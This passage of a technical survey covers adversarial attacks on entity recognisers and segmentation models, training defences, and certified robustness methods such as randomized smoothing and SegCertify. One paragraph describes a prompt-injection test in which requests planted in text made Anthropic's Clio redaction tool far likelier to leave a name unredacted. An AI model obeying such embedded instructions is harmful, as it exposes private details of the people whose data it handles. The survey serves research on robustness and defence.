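Simoncini and Spanakis (2021), in *SeqAttack*, adapted searches of this kind from text classification. The attacker sees the model's confidence scores but not its parameters, and tries to raise the average of the following quantity over all words that belong to entities:

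$$g_i=\begin{cases}1-p_i&\text{if the model tags word } i \text{ correctly}\\1&\text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct tag. Words outside entities contribute nothing, so the search gets no credit for making the model invent a name. Simoncini and Spanakis justify this by writing that the CoNLL-2003 metrics consider only true entities, but false entities do lower precision and therefore F1. An attacker who wanted the lowest F1 would include them.

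They attacked a BERT model on 256 CoNLL-2003 sentences that it had labelled almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98%. The search could query the model 512 times per sentence and ran for at most two minutes. An attack succeeded if the model got at least one entity wrong:

| Attack | What it could change | Sentences fooled | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Up to 5 character edits, names included | 78% | 49% |
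| BERT-Attack | Up to 40% of words, names excluded | 44% | 79% |
| CLARE | Words replaced or inserted, names excluded | 37% | 79% |
| DeepWordBug | Up to 30 character edits, names excluded | 30% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | Up to 5 character edits, names excluded | 27% | 89% |
| SCPN | The whole sentence, by paraphrase | 18% | 91% |

Allowing DeepWordBug to edit names raised its success rate from 27% to 78%, while allowing six times as many edits outside names raised it by only 3 points. The 78% probably includes some unfair cases, because five edits can destroy a short name, and two are enough to turn "Bari" into "bar".

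The word-level attacks use stricter rules to keep the correct tags valid. They don't change the original names, and they reject replacements that are themselves names. CLARE gives each inserted word the tag O. The paraphraser has to keep at least one of the original names, and every word that wasn't part of an entity in the original text gets the tag O.

Dirkson and colleagues search separately for each entity that the model originally labelled correctly. To attack its context, they first rank the other words by how much the model's score for the correct tag $y$ falls when they delete a word $w$ from the sentence $X$:

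$$I_w=F_y(X)-F_y(X_{-w})$$

If the deletion makes the model choose a wrong tag, the attack adds the increase in that tag's score. It then replaces words in ranked order, each with the most damaging synonym, until the model mislabels the whole entity or no words are left. A synonym must have the same part of speech and a similar word vector, and the new sentence must score as close in meaning to the original on an automatic measure. The attack never changes other entities.

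The context attack made BERT mislabel the whole entity in 36.3% of cases on CoNLL-2003 and 42.2% on W-NUT 2017, a set of online discussions with many unusual names. On two biomedical datasets, the figures were 20.2% and 38.8%. Over three quarters of the successful attacks on the two general datasets changed only one word. The most effective changes were usually one or two words away from the entity and often involved verbs. In a separate test on CoNLL-2003, removing the word ranking from the attack reduced its success rate from 37.3% to 9.5%, so an evaluation without a good search could have missed most of this weakness.

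Dirkson and colleagues also report partial successes, in which the model mislabels at least half, but not all, of an entity. On CoNLL-2003, they add a partial success rate of 51.0% to the full success rate and conclude that 87.3% of entities were partly or fully mislabeled. That total looks too high, because only names of more than one word can be partly mislabeled, and most names in CoNLL-2003 are single words. The 51.0% may already include the full successes.

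Their rules did not always preserve meaning or grammar. "Surfed" in "surfed the Internet" could become "paddled", and "open" could become "openness". Four volunteers with training in linguistics rated the altered sentences about half a point lower for grammar on a five-point scale.

The attack on the name itself replaces it with 50 random names of the same type from the dataset, one at a time, and succeeds if any of them fools the model. It succeeded for 97.5% of entities on CoNLL-2003, 89.5% on W-NUT and over 99% on the biomedical sets. The paper concludes that BERT can't recognise entities from context alone.

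This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attack could try 50 names for each entity. Suppose each random name had a 7% chance of fooling the model, independently of the others. At least one of the 50 would then succeed for $1-0.93^{50}$, or 97%, of entities. Real names differ in difficulty, so the average failure rate must have been somewhat higher than 7%, but it could still have been far below 97.5%. This fits with the drop of only four points that Srinivasan and Vajjala found when they shuffled the names in the same dataset. The model usually labels a single unfamiliar name correctly, even though an attacker who can choose among 50 will nearly always find one that fools it.

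### Attacks that change one word

Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023) argue in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* that many word swaps change the correct tags. In their example, an attack turns "the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" into "the 2000 soccer Paralympics", so a recogniser that no longer finds a place there is correct.

Their attack, ViBA, instead copies the first or last word of a name to another place in the sentence, away from any entity. Adding "Fischer" at the beginning of one sentence made the model miss "Paul Fischer" later on. The attack succeeds if tags away from the inserted word change, or if the inserted word's own tag changes when the researchers hide the original name.

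ViBA succeeded on 70.0% of English OntoNotes sentences against RoBERTa. Only 17% of entities triggered the first kind of success, while 53% triggered the second, which needn't involve an error. A model may reasonably treat a stray "Fischer" as a person because "Paul Fischer" appears in the same sentence. The 70.0% therefore measures how often predictions are unstable rather than how often they are wrong.

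Yang and colleagues also ran their own version of RockNER, which changed the model's predictions in only 17.1% of these sentences. This result is hard to reconcile with the 29-point fall in F1 that Lin and colleagues measured on a similar model, unless the two groups chose very different replacement names. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition (2023)* returns to changing the words most informative for recognising entities, and reports more successful attacks than strong baselines on three datasets.

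### Training on altered names

Lin and colleagues tried three ways of adding altered sentences to RoBERTa-CRF's training data. Entity switching replaces a name with one of the same type from another training sentence. Random masking replaces each letter of a name with a random letter but keeps the capitalization, so "Bari" might become "Xoqe". Mixing up takes one sentence up to and including a name, then adds the text that follows a name of the same type in another sentence.

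| Training data | Original | Names changed | Context changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 63.4% | 87.2% | 58.5% |
| With entity switching | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% | 59.1% |
| With random masking | 92.6% | 66.3% | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| With mixing up | 92.0% | 61.1% | 86.9% | 56.5% |

Random masking probably works best because a random string gives the model nothing to memorise, so it has to use the context. But random masking recovers only 1.5 of the 33.9 points lost when both names and context change, and it does slightly worse than ordinary training when only the context changes. Entity switching reuses names the model has already seen, so the model can't learn much about new ones from it.

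Simoncini and Spanakis trained models on the adversarial sentences their attacks found, then ran the attacks again on the new models, which is a better test than reusing the old adversarial sentences. They started with a BERT model trained on 5,000 sentences. Adding 2,000 sentences from DeepWordBug to the training data raised F1 under that attack from 51% to 79%, while F1 on clean text stayed at 90%. But the attack still fooled the new model on 82% of sentences, down from 89%.

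The F1 score may also exaggerate the improvement. In the sentences where the attack succeeded, the model got an average of 67% of the entities wrong by the attack's own count, which doesn't fit well with a recall of 79%. One possible explanation is that the attack's search in this experiment counted a swap between the B and I tags of the same type as an error, while common F1 software often ignores such swaps. The search may therefore have selected changes that cause errors the score doesn't count.

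Training with BERT-Attack reduced that attack's success rate from 20% to 12%, but the attack had only one minute per sentence. With two minutes and a stricter definition of success, it had fooled 44% of sentences on the earlier model, which had more training data. The shorter time limit probably limited the attack, so the 12% may be a poor estimate of how often an attacker with more time would succeed.

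Srinivasan and Vajjala retrained their models with 60% of the altered sentences and tested on the other 40%. F1 on altered text rose from 82% to 87% in English, from 75% to 85% in German and from 48% to 58% in Hindi. Fine-tuning the existing models, which doesn't require the original training data, did as well in English but worse in the other two languages.

These gains are hard to trust because the altered sentences came from the test set. Names were shuffled within that set, so the models may have seen the test names during training. This could also explain why retraining raised F1 on unaltered German text from 83% to 89%.

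### Noise-aware training

In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) trained recognisers to handle typing and scanning errors. Their noise process can replace or delete any character in a word, or insert a new one before or after it. During training, insertions, deletions and substitutions are equally likely, at a total noise level of 10%. The altered word keeps its original tag, on the assumption that a reader could still work out the tag.

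Their first method trains on both the clean sentence $x$ and the noisy one $\tilde x$, with correct tags $y$:

$$L_{\text{augm}}=L(x,y)+\alpha\,L(\tilde x,y)$$

The second adapts stability training, a method from image research. It uses the correct tags only for the clean sentence, and penalises the model when its tag probabilities for the noisy version differ:

$$L_{\text{stabil}}=L(x,y)+\alpha\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y_i\mid x)\,\|\,P(y_i\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

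where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They set $\alpha=1$ in their main experiments. For testing, they used error patterns from a text-scanning program and collections of human misspellings. These are the F1 scores on CoNLL-2003, with the harder of two sets of misspellings:

| Recogniser | Training | Clean text | Scanning errors | Misspellings |
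|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | Ordinary | 92.1% | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Flair | Noisy copies | 92.6% | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Flair | Stability | 92.0% | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.9% | 68.2% | 65.7% |
| BERT | Noisy copies | 90.8% | 79.3% | 75.4% |
| BERT | Stability | 91.0% | 78.2% | 73.5% |

Both methods recover about half of the lost F1 and reduce performance on clean text almost not at all. Training on the scanning program's real error patterns worked only slightly better than training on simple random noise, so a defender doesn't need to know the errors in advance. In Eger and Benz's tests on part-of-speech tagging, however, training on one set of spelling attacks helped little against another. Random noise probably helped more here because scanning errors and misspellings mostly consist of the same small insertions, deletions and substitutions as the training noise.

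Even the better model in the table loses about 8 points to scanning errors. Namysl and colleagues also tried running a spell checker first, but it didn't help and lowered accuracy on clean text. They didn't test the models against an attacker who picks the worst typo for each word, and training on misspelt versions of familiar names doesn't obviously help with new ones.

None of these defences comes with a certificate, so a longer or better search could always find more errors.

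### Language models and the redaction of names

Large language models can recognise entities from a written instruction, without training on labelled examples. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models on Wikipedia sentences with 17 kinds of small edits, and compared them with smaller models trained for the task. GPT-4o made the edits, and human annotators checked them and updated the labels where needed. Each kind of edit covered about 100 sentences.

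Their score is the average change in F1 per sentence, whether up or down, so a high score means unstable predictions and not necessarily worse ones:

| Model | Spelling | Capitals | Names from other regions | Average of all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 4.3 | 0.9 | 25.1 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.9 | 15.3 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 26.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 11.3 | 22.3 | 7.5 |
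| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 22.0 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 27.8 | 13.0 |

Names and cultural terms from less represented regions changed the results most. Otmakhova and colleagues found that the models mostly recognised these entities more easily than the originals, the opposite of what the RockNER results would suggest.

The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were the least stable. For every other kind of edit, however harmless, DeepSeek R1's score was between 8 and 15. Part of this instability may be ordinary variation between answers, which would appear even without an edit.

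Errors matter more when a model is used to find and remove names, because one missed name can identify someone. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put these names into short texts that would suit either meaning. One example is "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", which uses a real surname that resembles the mineral adamite.

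Across 12 language models, recall was 20–40% lower for these names than for 200 common American first names. Even the strongest models missed or misclassified up to 20% of them on average. The texts are deliberately ambiguous, so a human reader might make many of the same mistakes. For redaction, though, a cautious system should probably remove any word that might be a name. Newer models generally had better recall, but they weren't consistently better at avoiding false alarms.

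Unlike ordinary taggers, language models may also follow instructions in the text they are labelling, which can interfere with their output. Pham and colleagues tested this on Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models while removing private details. They added requests that a user might write innocently, or an attacker on purpose, such as keeping the term "Adomite" intact. These requests could make Clio four times as likely to leave an ambiguous name in its output.

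In *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used language models to alter test sentences in varied ways for several extraction tasks. Both language models and other systems did significantly worse on the altered text. The researchers then trained on only 15% of the data, choosing the examples with the highest loss, and improved performance by a relative average of 7.5% across three tasks.

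There is less evidence about open-label recognisers, which accept whatever entity types the user names. *ProUIE (2026)* compares several of them, including UniversalNER and GoLLIE, on ordinary test sets, some from domains outside the models' training data. High scores on these sets are not evidence that the models can handle altered names or typos.

No one seems to have published a worst-case search, like those in SeqAttack or *Breaking BERT*, against a current language model doing entity recognition. The tests by Otmakhova and colleagues and by Pham and colleagues mostly use fixed sets of altered or ambiguous text, and many of the tested models have since been replaced. Current models may well do better on the same sentences, but their failure rate against an attacker who can try hundreds of edits is unknown.

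## Guarantees for many predictions made from one input

A certificate holds even against attacks that no one has tried. Taggers and segmentation models make many predictions from each input, so they need many certificates, which makes the statistics harder. The shared input also helps the defender, because an attacker has to use one altered input against all the predictions.

### Smoothing a single prediction

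Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that decides by vote. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most frequent answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each pixel value. According to *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter were the first to use this method to certify large networks on large images, in 2019.

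Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class under noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The vote stays the same for every perturbation $\delta$ whose total length $\|\delta\|_2$ is at most

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.64 for 95%. Certification usually uses the worst case for the runner-up, $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a class that wins 95% of the time, the radius is 0.41.

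The formula works because altering the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If the move is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so $f$ must still give mostly the same answers. The worst case for the defender is that all the copies with a different answer lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the cloud. Then $p_A$ falls to

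$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it. It picks the likely winning class from a first batch of noisy copies, then uses a second batch to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with high probability, typically 99.9%. If the bound isn't above one half, it abstains. Even if all 100 copies in a batch agree, the bound is only 93%, so a larger radius requires either more copies or more noise, and more noise makes $f$ less accurate.

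The guarantee applies to the vote $g$, not to the original model $f$, and a guaranteed label can still be wrong.

The radius limits the total length of the perturbation, whereas most of the attacks described earlier limit the change to each pixel value. These limits differ greatly for large images, such as a full Cityscapes image, which has 6.3 million colour values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every one of them by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 39, nearly a hundred times the radius of 0.41. Certificates of this kind therefore do not cover attacks at the usual budgets.

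### Unstable pixels and false guarantees

The simplest way to certify a segmentation model, which is to treat the whole label map as one class and take a single majority vote over noisy copies of the image, fails even on very small images. If a model gives each of 100 pixels its usual label in 99% of noisy copies, and the errors are independent, only 37% of the copies produce the same complete map, so no map has a majority.

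Alternatively, the certifier can take a separate vote for each pixel and use the smallest radius for the whole image. One unstable pixel, such as one on the edge between a car and the road, then makes the radius tiny or forces the certifier to abstain on the whole image.

Separate votes also let false guarantees accumulate, because each estimate has a small chance $\alpha$ of producing one. With $\alpha=0.001$, the two million pixels of a Cityscapes image could produce about 2,000 false guarantees. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false guarantee in the image below 0.001, but makes each test much harder to pass.

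### SegCertify

The method that Fischer and colleagues developed, SegCertify, gives up on unstable pixels so that it can certify the others. It fixes a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half and tests whether each pixel's winning class has a probability above $\tau$:

1. Segment a few noisy copies of the image (10 in the main experiments) and note the most frequent class for each pixel.
2. Segment $n$ new copies and count how often each pixel receives that class.
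3. For each pixel, calculate the p-value, which is the probability of so high a count if the class's true probability were only $\tau$.
4. Correct for the number of tests, return the class for every pixel that passes, and abstain on the rest.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the returned classes are stable against any perturbation of length up to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Every certified pixel has the same radius because the test only establishes that each probability is above $\tau$. Agreement of 99% doesn't enlarge a pixel's radius, but the very small p-value makes the pixel easier to certify after the multiple-testing correction.

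With $\tau=0.75$ and 100 copies, a single test at $\alpha=0.001$ requires at least 89 copies to agree. The Bonferroni correction for two million pixels raises this to 98. SegCertify uses the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below $\alpha/N$, the next below $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on until one fails. The threshold loosens as pixels pass, so once 90% have passed, the next needs only 97 agreeing copies.

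Fischer and colleagues' theorem is slightly too strong. They write that the model's output on a certified pixel stays the same under attack. But a perturbation of length $R$ can lower the winning class's probability from just above $\tau$ to just above one half. No other class can win, but the model may abstain on that pixel. The guarantee holds in full for a model that always returns the majority class.

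They tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images with HRNetV2, a segmentation network that they had trained on noisy images. They also ran the network on shrunken images, which is faster, and enlarged the results:

| Model and image scale | Radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Pixels abstained on | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, full | – | 97% | 81% | – | 0.5 |
| Noise-trained model, full | – | 91% | 57% | – | 0.5 |
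| SegCertify, full | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| SegCertify, full | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| SegCertify, half | 0.17 | 88% | 54% | 6% | 76 |
| SegCertify, half | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| SegCertify, quarter | 0.41 | 83% | 42% | 11% | 229 |
| SegCertify, quarter | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

Most of the loss in mIoU comes from training on noise rather than from the certification. Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which is why accuracy at a radius of 0.34 is 86% at half size but 34% at full size. SegCertify does worse on PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with 59 classes, where it reaches at most 55% pixel accuracy, compared with 77% for the ordinary model.

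The mIoU figures are not worst-case values, because an attacker may be able to change the prediction at any pixel where the model abstained. Each such pixel that is wrongly assigned to a class lowers that class's IoU.

### Falling back to a coarser class

SegCertify abstains on a pixel when the predicted labels differ across the noisy copies, even if the only labels are car and truck. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) certify a coarser class in such cases. Their hierarchy for Cityscapes puts bus under vehicle, and vehicle under dynamic obstacle. If the model labels a pixel car in 55 of 100 copies and truck in the other 45, neither class passes the test, but vehicle does because it covers all 100 labels.

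The method, AdaptiveCertify, chooses each pixel's level from the first batch of noisy copies. It averages the model's class probabilities over that batch and chooses a coarser level when the gap between the top two classes is smaller. It then converts the labels from the second batch to that level and runs the same test as SegCertify. Choosing the level from the second batch would invalidate the test, because the certifier could pick whichever level happened to pass.

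A certifier could avoid abstaining altogether by labelling everything with the coarsest class, so Anani and colleagues give less credit for coarser labels. With $K$ classes in total, a correct certified label that covers $G$ of them earns

$$1-\frac{\log G}{\log K}$$

An exact class earns 1. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a label that covers two of them earns 0.76. They call the average over all pixels the certified information gain, and uncertified or wrong pixels earn nothing. On 100 images from each of four datasets, they measured:

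| Dataset | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC, driving in bad conditions | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| PASCAL Context | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff, 171 classes | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

AdaptiveCertify abstains on a fifth to a third fewer pixels, but the information gain hardly rises, and the model is no more robust than before. The benefit depends on what the labels are for. For a driverless car, recognising that something is a vehicle probably matters more than identifying which kind. Pixels at object boundaries remain the hardest to certify, and on Cityscapes the method still abstains on 13.7% of them, down from 19.3%.

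### One altered input against every prediction

SegCertify certifies each pixel separately and then counts the certified pixels. This count can be too low because it assumes the attacker can use a different altered image against each pixel. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2021) instead counts how many predictions are guaranteed to stay unchanged when the attacker must use a single altered input against all of them.

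Suppose an entity recogniser labels the three names in "Dr Rossi flew to Bari with Fiat", and the attacker may replace one word. Suppose also that each label depends on only one word outside the name, and that the names themselves are off limits:

| Word the attacker replaces | Label of "Rossi" | Label of "Bari" | Label of "Fiat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr | may change | safe | safe |
| to | safe | may change | safe |
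| with | safe | safe | may change |

For each of the three labels, there is an edit that may change it, so certifying the labels separately guarantees none of them. But the attacker can replace only one word, which changes at most one label, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least two stay the same. If the attacker could replace two words, it would still guarantee one.

In symbols, let $\mathbb H^{(n)}$ be the set of altered inputs for which a certificate protects prediction $n$, and let $\mathbb B$ be the set of inputs the attacker can produce. Then

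$$\min_{x'\in\mathbb B}\sum_n \mathbb 1\big[x'\in\mathbb H^{(n)}\big]\;\ge\;\sum_n\min_{x'\in\mathbb B}\mathbb 1\big[x'\in\mathbb H^{(n)}\big]$$

The left side uses the one input that does the most damage overall, while the right side uses the worst input for each prediction separately. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.

Checking every possible input is usually out of the question, so Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues solve a budget problem instead. For each prediction, they need to know which parts of the input can affect it and the smallest number of changes, $p_n$, that its own certificate can't rule out. Let $b_d$ be the number of changes the attacker makes to part $d$, and let $t_n$ be 1 if prediction $n$ might break. With a total budget of $r$ changes, the attacker solves

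$$\max_{b,\,t}\;\sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{d\text{ affects }n}b_d\;\ge\;p_n t_n,\qquad\sum_d b_d\le r$$

A prediction is safe unless the attacker makes at least $p_n$ changes to the parts of the input that affect it. Computing the worst case in whole numbers is slow for large inputs, so the method allows fractions, such as half a change. This gives the attacker options that don't exist in reality, so the guarantee remains valid but may be weaker.

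The experiments used graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using information from nearby nodes. On Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 nodes, the attacker deletes node attributes. Collective counting raised the average number of deletions covered by the certificate from 7 to 352. This shows that the principle works, but each prediction depended only on nodes at most two links away, so an attacker had to spread the deletions over the whole network to break many predictions.

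The gain disappears without such locality. If replacing "to" could change all three labels in the example, a collective certificate would guarantee nothing either. Models such as BERT let every word influence every label, and a conditional random field can spread a change in one tag to other tags in the sentence.

### Localized smoothing for images

Collective counting also gains nothing from SegCertify's certificates. Each one covers all perturbations up to a certain length, wherever they are in the image, so a perturbation whose length exceeds the certified radii of several pixels falls outside all of those pixels' certificates at once. Certificates can show that an attacker must divide the budget only if they account for where the changes are.

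Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, do this by varying the noise across the image. They divide the image into a grid and hold a separate vote for each cell. For that vote, they add little noise near the cell and more noise further away. If a model labels pixels mainly from their surroundings, it can tolerate heavy noise in distant regions, and the certificate becomes correspondingly stronger there. For pixel $n$, it covers every altered image $x'$ with

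$$\sum_d\frac{(x'_d-x_d)^2}{\big(s^{(n)}_d\big)^2}<\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_n)\big)^2$$

where $s^{(n)}_d$ is the noise level at pixel value $d$ and $q_n$ is the probability of the winning class. A change in a region with heavy noise uses up less of the allowance. If the noise is equal everywhere, the formula reduces to the ordinary radius. A linear program like the one above then finds how many pixels one perturbation could break.

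They tested localized smoothing on 100 PASCAL VOC images, shrunk to half size, with a U-Net, a convolutional segmentation network. With one choice of noise levels, separate counting certified nothing beyond a perturbation length of 0.45, while the linear program raised this limit to 1.15. In a comparison using 10,240 noisy copies for each vote, SegCertify had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average certified radius of 0.24 at a noise level of 0.1. Localized smoothing could achieve an mIoU 6.1 points higher with a radius of 0.25.

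That comparison doesn't account for the number of noisy copies each method uses. Localized smoothing with a grid of 15 cells needs 15 sets, or 153,600 copies per image. When Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues gave SegCertify the same total, it did better over most of the range, and localized smoothing kept its advantage only for some of the more accurate models. They conclude that a U-Net is local enough to benefit from localized smoothing in principle, but not enough to make up for splitting the copies among 15 votes.

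Localized smoothing clearly performed better when they forced the model to be strictly local by blacking out everything outside each cell of a two-by-two grid. Few people would want such a model, because recognising an object often requires looking beyond a quarter of the image. Networks that use context across the whole image, such as PSPNet and PSANet, should benefit less from localized smoothing than a U-Net, since Nakka and Salzmann could change how these networks labelled an object by perturbing distant parts of the image.

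### Noise that follows the data

A more recent method shapes the noise to match the natural variation between images. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, November 2026) takes the 500 training images closest to each input, finds the main directions in which they vary, and adds noise only along those. On a dataset of labelled faces, this certified 84.3% of pixels correctly at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 26.9% for ordinary smoothing.

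However, the two figures describe different guarantees. The new certificate covers only combinations of at most 500 directions, far fewer than the number of pixel values in an image, so an attacker who changes a single pixel will almost certainly leave the certified region. One method also multiplies the natural variation by the noise setting, while the other uses the setting directly as the amount of noise, so equal settings don't mean equal noise. Niazi and colleagues present their method as a guarantee against natural variation, and it shouldn't count as protection against the attacks in the earlier sections.

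### Certificates without random copies

Certification can be much faster if the network itself limits how much its output can change. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if altering its input by some length never alters its output by more than $L$ times that length. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a version of DeepLabV3 with a known $L$. If a correctly labelled pixel's top score exceeds the second by $m$, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least

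$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

to flip it. The $\sqrt2$ is there because the cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise the second by $m/2$ each, which changes the output by a length of $m/\sqrt2$.

This limit applies to all the scores together, so the attacker has to share one budget among the pixels. Flipping several pixels means changing separate parts of the output, and the squares of their radii add up. With a perturbation of length $\epsilon$, the attacker can flip at most the largest number $n$ for which

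$$R_1^2+R_2^2+\dots+R_n^2\le\epsilon^2$$

when the radii are in increasing order. Three pixels with radii of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09 are all individually vulnerable to a perturbation of length 0.1. Together they aren't, because the first two use up 0.0089 of the available 0.01, so at least one survives. This is collective counting without any assumption of locality.

On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Massena and colleagues certified 81.8% pixel accuracy at a perturbation length of 0.1, compared with 83.1% for SegCertify run on an ordinary DeepLabV3. At a length of 0.17, the gap widened to 77.3% against 84.8%. Their method took about 0.1 seconds per image, while SegCertify took about a minute. Their certificates also avoid the small chance of error that comes with sampling. However, the method needs a specially built network, which rules out standard transformers because their attention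 layers aren't Lipschitz.

A valid guarantee can still be of little use. On endoscopy images, the method guaranteed only that a perturbation of length 0.1 couldn't make the network miss more than 61% of polyp pixels.

### Certified defence against patches

Limits on the length of a perturbation don't suit patch attacks. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence against these attacks called Demasked Smoothing. It makes several copies of the image with different parts masked, fills in the gaps with an inpainting model, and segments each copy with any existing segmentation model.

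**Recovery** methods are designed to keep the right label despite the patch. In the most effective version, the defender divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies, each showing every fifth column and hiding the rest. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If a pixel gets the same label in all five copies of the clean image, it will keep that label in at least three after the attack, so the majority vote can't change.

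**Detection** only raises an alert. The defender keeps the model's normal output and also runs the model on copies of the image, each masked in a different place, so that at least one copy completely hides any possible patch. The model labels that copy the same way whether or not the patch is there. The method certifies a pixel if, on the clean image, its label in every masked copy matches the normal output. If a patch later changes the pixel's label, the new label will differ from the one in the copy that hides the patch, which triggers an alert.

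These are the results on ADE20K, where "certified" means the share of pixels that are both certified and correct:

| Mode and patch size | Model | mIoU, clean images | Certified | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 1% of the image | BEiT-B | 53.1% | 63.6% | 20.0% |
| Detection, 1% of the image | PSPNet | 44.4% | 60.6% | 20.1% |
| Recovery, 0.5% of the image | BEiT-B | 24.9% | 46.2% | – |
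| Recovery, 0.5% of the image | PSPNet | 19.2% | 44.9% | – |

Recovery roughly halves the mIoU on clean images, because the model has to label scenes mostly reconstructed from a few strips. Detection leaves the output unchanged but raises false alerts on a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels in a clean image, so a driverless car that reacted to every alert would hardly be usable.

Small objects get the least protection. With BEiT-B in detection mode, the certified share of a class's pixels averages 57% for classes that fill large areas, such as road and sky, but 33% over all classes. In recovery mode, the figures are 41% and 13%. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a patch can cover a small object completely.

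The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size in advance. The patches that Nesti and colleagues pasted into Cityscapes photographs covered almost 9% of the image, many times the sizes in the table. Yatsura and colleagues found that detection still certified many pixels when patches covered 5% of the image, while recovery got steadily worse as patches grew to 2%.

They certify each pixel separately, as Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues point out. A single patch can be in only one place, so counting pixels collectively over all patch positions might guarantee more of them without changing the model.

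### No certificates for taggers so far

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues say their method could work for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition, but they computed certificates only for graphs. No one seems to have published a certificate for a tagger or an entity recogniser since.

Existing certificates for altered text mostly apply to classifiers that give one label to a whole text. *SAFER* (2020) covers word substitutions, *CERT-ED* (2024) also covers added and deleted words, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers a limited number of edits without using random copies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies individual words and phrases, but in text that a language model generates, and against tampering with the training data instead of the input.

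For text, defining the guarantee is harder than handling the number of predictions. A SegCertify-style test with $\tau=0.75$ and $\alpha=0.001$ would need only 91 agreeing copies out of 100 for a 20-word sentence, compared with 98 for a Cityscapes image. But if the attacker may insert or delete words, the altered sentence has a different number of tags, so the certificate must specify which tags to compare. Entity F1 also depends on whole names. To guarantee that a recogniser still finds "Angela Merkel", a certificate has to protect the tags of both words and rule out an I-PER tag on the next word, which would extend the name. A high share of certified tags could therefore leave many entities without a guarantee.

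## What changes when an image defence is applied to text

The claim that robustness transfers between images and text can mean three things. It can mean that a defence invented for images also works on text, that a finding about images (such as how much a defence reduces accuracy) also holds for text, or that a single trained model resists attacks on both. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, adversarial training could work well on both images and text even if making a model robust to image attacks didn't make it more robust to text attacks.

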